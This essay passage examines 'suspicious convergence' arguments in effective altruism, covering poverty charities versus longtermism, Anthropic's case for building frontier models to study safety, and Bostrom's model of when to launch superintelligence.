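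The researcher said only that these cases were consistent with widespread bias, and they have another explanation. People tend to re-examine the projects that look best, and those are the ones whose estimates are most likely to be too high by chance. The food charity's reviewer added that it stood out for its transparency, not for being unusually bad. Not all internal assessments are favourable. A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, replied that every time they investigated an AI-related project, they concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good.

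### Two defences

Michelle Hutchinson, who was running the charitable pledge organisation Giving What We Can, offered a more innocent explanation for some suspicious claims. She was deeply uncertain which cause was best, but people assumed from her job that she favoured fighting global poverty and kept asking her to defend it. The organisers of one conference, for example, invited her to make the case for fighting poverty on a panel where others would speak for animals and for preventing human extinction. If she presented the best argument that fighting poverty does the most for the far future, a listener could easily think she believed the conclusion.

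Someone who has agreed to defend a cause will do so whether or not it is the best one. The fact that the speaker defends it therefore gives Eleanor no reason to change her 11% estimate and no evidence about the speaker's motives. She can still learn from the arguments in the speech.

Hutchinson conceded that people who keep defending one view may come to believe it, and disliked the panel format partly for that reason. Barron and colleagues found no such change in belief among participants who knew that their answers might influence someone else's donation. But those participants could share only their stated beliefs and values, not arguments, so the result is weak evidence about people who repeatedly argue for a cause.

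Another reader defended the claim that animal charities are best for the far future. The reader wrote that some animal advocates, influenced by the writer Brian Tomasik, don't regard human survival as good in itself. Tomasik thinks that if humanity spreads into space, it will more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. On this view, the priority is to make any such future more humane, which requires the people who shape it to care about animals. If a recommended animal charity is the most effective way to spread that concern, it is also the best charity for the far future.

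This answer is much better than an appeal to unspecified flow-through effects because it gives a mechanism and explains why someone might rank values above survival. But it still depends on the recommended charities influencing people who will live centuries from now. Nobody chose the charities for that influence, and one that improves conditions on farms may do little to change anyone's values. Tomasik also mentions a rival approach, in which people who want to reduce suffering accept others' plans for space in exchange for stronger safeguards. An advocate of animal charities would have to compare that approach with trying to change values.

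### Whether to accuse Oliver

Lewis sees several drawbacks in telling Oliver that he is biased. Oliver can easily accuse Eleanor of bias in return, for instance by saying that her idea of what is good is too narrow, and the exchange may then turn personal. The dispute may also be impossible to settle, because Oliver can say that he committed to the opera only after an honest inquiry showed it was best. Lewis thinks most such claims are mistaken, but it is hard to prove that any particular one is.

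General accusations may not achieve much either. A year after publishing the critique of effective altruism, the Rethink Priorities researcher knew of no important decision it had improved, and decided to make future criticisms more precise. Eleanor could be more precise by asking Oliver which other uses of the money he compared with the opera. He can answer without defending his character, and she will learn from his answer.

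Another commenter thought that effective altruists rationalise because the movement expects them to follow the strongest argument wherever it leads. If it were acceptable to care more about some causes than others, Oliver could say that he loves the opera. The commenter recognised that he might also treat this as an answer to every criticism.

Lewis grants that it is sometimes reasonable to dismiss partisans without hearing them out, since time is limited and impartial sources may be available. More often, he thinks, Eleanor should keep talking to Oliver. She may be wrong about his bias, and talking to him could reveal this. Talking may also be the best way to persuade him or anyone else listening, and he may know things she doesn't. Her suspicion rests partly on her opinion that the opera does little for human welfare. If she stopped listening to everyone who seemed biased by that standard,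 she would rarely hear anything that could change her opinion.

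## How the test fares in disputes over poverty, the long-term future and AI risk

The claim that helping the poor now is also the best way to help the far future has more serious defenders than Oliver's claim about the opera. The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested that if we live at a turning point in history, helping people out of poverty is as likely to be useful as almost anything else. An effective altruist with experience of UK policy quoted Singer in a Forum post that gives ten reasons to expect longtermists and neartermists to agree.

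The author calls the arguments weak and concludes only that agreement would not be "surprising and suspicious", whether or not it exists. The author also admits that the case feels contrived and that someone could probably make a similar one for disagreement. A commenter found several of the arguments unconvincing and answered them one by one.

### Shared problems, feedback and long plans

One argument starts from the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put that risk at one in six over the following century. The post spreads this evenly over the years and gets a 1 in 600 chance of dying in such a catastrophe each year, about 32 times the average person's chance of dying from malaria. The comparison is rough, because Ord's figure was a personal judgement and an existential catastrophe need not kill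 everyone. The commenter objected instead that a donor needs to know how much of a danger money can remove, and doubted that anyone could prevent global catastrophes cheaply enough to compete with malaria nets if only present lives count.

Another argument is about learning from mistakes. The author thinks most attempts to do good fail, and the people making them usually believe they are succeeding. The best actions may therefore all be among the few whose results someone can measure, so longtermists and neartermists would have to choose from the same short list. The commenter replied that trials measure the wrong effects. A trial can show that nets prevent deaths this year, but if most of their effects lie centuries ahead, it can't show how large those effects are or whether they are good. This seems right, although the commenter conceded that longtermists had not taken the same problem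 seriously enough in their own work. If nobody can predict distant effects, there is one less reason to prefer the alternatives to nets, but that doesn't make nets the best choice for the future.

The author also invites readers to make their best plan for the next trillion years, then to ignore nine tenths of that time and plan again. The two plans will probably be identical, and it is hard to say how short the horizon must be before they differ. In practice, planners seldom go into detail beyond 10 to 25 years, and they try to leave their successors in a strong position. A neartermist might do the same, since people alive today will also live beyond that point. The author estimates that 66% of the value of their lives falls after it, but this counts whole lifetimes rather than the years people have left. Someone with 40 years left, which is about average, would live only 15 of them, or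 38%, after the first 25.

The commenter agreed that detailed long-term plans are fragile, but expected the two sides to disagree about what a strong position is. Longtermists would want to build the abilities that serve longtermist goals. The argument also compares long plans only with even longer ones. Donors who buy malaria nets aren't following a hundred-year plan, so the similarity between a hundred-year plan and a trillion-year plan doesn't tell them whether to switch.

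The author replied with examples from experience. Longtermists and neartermists had joined the same coalition against short-term thinking in the UK government. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, had ranked planning for risks such as pandemics high on a list of neartermist policy ideas. Some of the author's acquaintances worked for longtermist organisations, which needed talent, and donated to neartermist ones, which needed money. The coalition and the pandemic plans did well by both standards, as Lewis would expect, but nobody showed that they were best by either. The acquaintances had found that no single cause was the best use of both their work and their donations.

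Near the end of the post, the author makes a better point, suggesting that the answer depends on the person. A programmer might do AI safety research as a longtermist but earn money to donate as a neartermist, while a policy-maker might try to improve the same institutions in either case. The policy-maker has fewer options, so it is less surprising if the same one is best on both views.

### Strong longtermism and malaria nets

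Strong longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, allows the same option to be best for both the present and the far future, which begins perhaps a century from now. It consists of two claims about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its money. The first is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that every such option does much more good in the far future than before it.

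Their benchmark for near-term good is malaria nets, which they take to save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They argue that some other spending is expected to do far more good in the long run. The comparison leaves out the nets' own long-run effects, and they accept that nets might also turn out to be the best way to help the far future. They think this unlikely and, in a footnote citing Lewis, call it a "surprising and suspicious convergence".

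That footnote is more important than its position suggests. The smallest future in Greaves and MacAskill's table of scenarios contains 10^14 lives. With a future of that size, $100 that lowers the chance of extinction by one in four quadrillion saves an expected 0.025 lives. Spending $100 on malaria nets could conceivably change that chance indirectly by as much, in either direction. A larger future raises the stakes of both nets and work to prevent extinction, so its size can't settle which to fund. Lewis's argument favours the work to prevent extinction, since people choose it for its effect on the far future and nobody chose nets for that reason. But donors still need to estimate how much each lowers the risk.

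### Global health as capacity-building

Chappell offers a long-term case for health charities in *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*. Chappell thinks donors who care only about near-term suffering should be open to helping animals instead, so neartermism is a poor reason to favour human health. The better reason, Chappell argues, is that healthy people can work, learn and deal with future problems. Chappell calls this "reliable global capacity growth" and recommends it to funders who care about the future but distrust long shots such as work on AI risk.

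Vasco Grilo replied that it would be a somewhat surprising and suspicious convergence if the best charities for health were also the best for capacity. GiveWell, which recommends many of the health charities that effective altruists support, looks for those that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Grilo suggested several alternatives for building capacity, including AI governance, better decisions in important institutions and the protection of liberal democracy. Another commenter thought that a funder who adopted Chappell's goal would spend more on education and choose whom to help by their future ability to contribute. In the commenter's view, the funder would also have to stop concentrating on infant deaths or start trying to raise birth rates.

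Chappell answered that preventing infant deaths is an extremely cheap way to add capacity and that GiveWell had looked for promising education programmes and found none. People in rich countries may produce more, but lives in poor countries cost so much less to save that helping there is probably still better. Chappell accepted that if these judgements were wrong, the money should go elsewhere.

One critic thought it dishonest to give a funder a new rationale for grants it had made for other reasons, which is close to what Lewis calls a rearguard action. Chappell replied that funders should actually change their beliefs. The proposal partly passes one of Lewis's checks, because the new goal changes some funding choices. Care for elderly and dying people adds little capacity, so Chappell would make it compete with animal charities. But Chappell isn't sure that anyone can find a better measure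 of capacity than years of healthy life, which health funders already use. If funders stay with that measure, they will keep choosing much the same charities, whether or not those are the best at building capacity.

### Assuming no overlap

People who heed Lewis's warning can make the opposite mistake. Another Forum author noticed a tendency, in themselves and others, to assume that nothing good for the present is also good for the distant future. The author's example is giving cash to very poor people. In one study, recipients ended up with 40% more durable goods than a comparison group. Some recipients also spend the money on schooling or new businesses, so cash may contribute to long-run growth. The author thinks cash transfers probably aren't the best option for longtermists, but that longtermists shouldn't dismiss them.

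Weak convergence supports this complaint. Suppose that one person lists the ten best of a hundred projects for the present and another the ten best for the future. If the two standards are unrelated, the lists will share one project on average, with a one-in-three chance of sharing none. At a correlation of 0.25, they will typically share about two, so it would be mildly surprising if they shared none. The author observed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist and global health grants didn't seem to overlap, but a funder that files each grant under a single heading will find no overlap, regardless of what the grants achieve.

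### Building models to make them safe

A LessWrong reader offered that site's arguments for AI safety research as a far-future example of suspicious convergence. The arguments all reached the same conclusion, but they did not rank AI safety research first on two standards, so Lewis's point that one option is unlikely to come first on both doesn't apply. The reader's suspicion is still reasonable, because a site founded partly to promote a conclusion will collect arguments for it whether or not it is true.

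A Forum reader suggested a closer parallel to Oliver's claim, namely that building enormous language models is both a good way to make AI more capable and the best way to make it safe. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Anthropic, which builds such models, gives a version of this argument. The company says a major reason it exists is that safety researchers need to study "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. It argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need to use them to prove it. *The Checklist*, a later post by an Anthropic researcher, likewise describes much of the company's safety work as dependent on access to frontier technology.

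Anthropic's claim is weaker than the one the Forum reader described. The company thinks safety research requires frontier models, and it admits a "difficult trade-off" because such research could speed up dangerous technology. If the best products and the best experiments both need large models, some overlap between them is unsurprising. But researchers who need access to a large model don't necessarily need to build it themselves, and needing access doesn't settle how soon anyone should build the next one or whether to sell it.

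A critic on LessWrong objected that Anthropic's reasoning seemed to favour building larger models whatever the facts were. Anthropic describes three possibilities: making AI safe may be easy, difficult but achievable, or practically impossible. An employee said the staff's views averaged out to roughly equal weight on each. In the easy case, building larger models does little harm. In the intermediate case it helps researchers find solutions, and in the hopeless case it lets the company gather evidence and warn the world. The critic thought Anthropic could therefore conclude "actually scaling is good" in response to any argument. If nobody can predict when new abilities will emerge, the critic would rather stop and work out how they emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

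A policy that is right in three such different worlds resembles a diet that is best on four counts. Anthropic says it would act differently if it learned that safety was nearly impossible, perhaps by joining an effort to halt AI progress, but until then its next step is the same in all three cases. Another reader pointed out that if several groups estimate how hard safety is, those that err towards optimism will be the most willing to build.

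Outsiders can look for cases in which the company gave something up for safety. By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also kept most of its capabilities research private, though a company might do that for commercial reasons. Later critics on the Forum accuse Anthropic of turning from cautious demonstrations to commercial and military work, and of releasing frontier models after giving people the impression that it would not push the frontier. If they are right, the company now gives up fewer sales for safety, and outsiders have more reason for suspicion, though researchers might still need large models.

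### AI risk for people alive now

Some people claim that AI risk is a top priority whether or not future generations count. Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, cites a forecast that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If such a system turned on humanity, it would kill the reader and everyone the reader knows, which is reason enough to worry. Alexander thinks longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" seldom disagree in ways that affect what they do. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* makes a similar argument.

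Agreement about the danger is unsurprising, because the same event would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. The agreement has a shared cause, just as one great storm can bring extreme rain to two weather stations. But people who agree about the danger may still disagree about whether preventing it is the best use of money.

Alexander calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about 7,000 present lives, which good health charities could save for $30 million. A donor who counts only people alive now should therefore fund work to prevent extinction if it achieves that reduction for less. Alexander thinks $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than that. But Eli Lifland has argued that reducing existential risk isn't much more effective than the best neartermist work if future generations don't count.

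A longtermist can justify spending far more. With 10^14 future lives at stake and the same price of about $4,000 per life, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth $400 billion. The two donors will agree on cheap projects, but when those run out, the neartermist will go back to buying nets while the longtermist funds more expensive projects to reduce the risk.

MacAskill, replying to Alexander, was unsure whether the two sides agreed and thought any agreement was fragile. People who care about AI only for the sake of those now alive might notice how much they could gain from it, decide the risk was comparatively small and try to speed up AI progress. If progress slowed, they might lose interest. They might also neglect the danger that people will use a perfectly obedient AI to make bad values permanent. MacAskill thinks this danger accounts for much of what the future could lose.

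### When to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since worked out what people alive now stand to gain. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Suppose that they must either launch it immediately, with a chance x that it kills everyone, or never launch it. Launching increases their life expectancy if

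(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom told critics that the calculation doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, since it leaves out considerations such as how the benefits are distributed and whether extra centuries are worth as much as the first decades. His fuller models include the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. In these models, it is usually best to launch immediately if the risk is low and to delay if it is higher, typically by less than ten years, or longer if people value distant years of life less.

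Someone concerned with humanity's survival would usually wait longer. In such models, another year's delay is worthwhile if the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the chance of losing the benefits during that year. Existing people lose the benefits if they die first, at a rate of about 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left, whereas humanity loses them only if some other catastrophe ends civilisation first.

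Suppose launching AGI today carries a 50% risk of ending civilisation, each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance per year of ending civilisation. People alive now would maximise their own life expectancy by launching after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. They would maximise humanity's chance of survival by waiting about 38 years, until the risk is below 1%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) describes the same conflict, in which a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

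So it is not very surprising if both views make AI risk a top priority, but it would be surprising if both favoured the same launch date. Bostrom doesn't claim that they do, and explains in a note on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves out the analysis for humanity as a whole and that other factors matter to the final decision. The mathematician Olle Häggström still classes the paper as accelerationism and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another reader welcomed the paper on the grounds that delaying medical progress would harm billions of living people.

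The two dates would be closer if people alive now cared about more than their own lifespans. A reader told Bostrom that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and Bostrom agreed.
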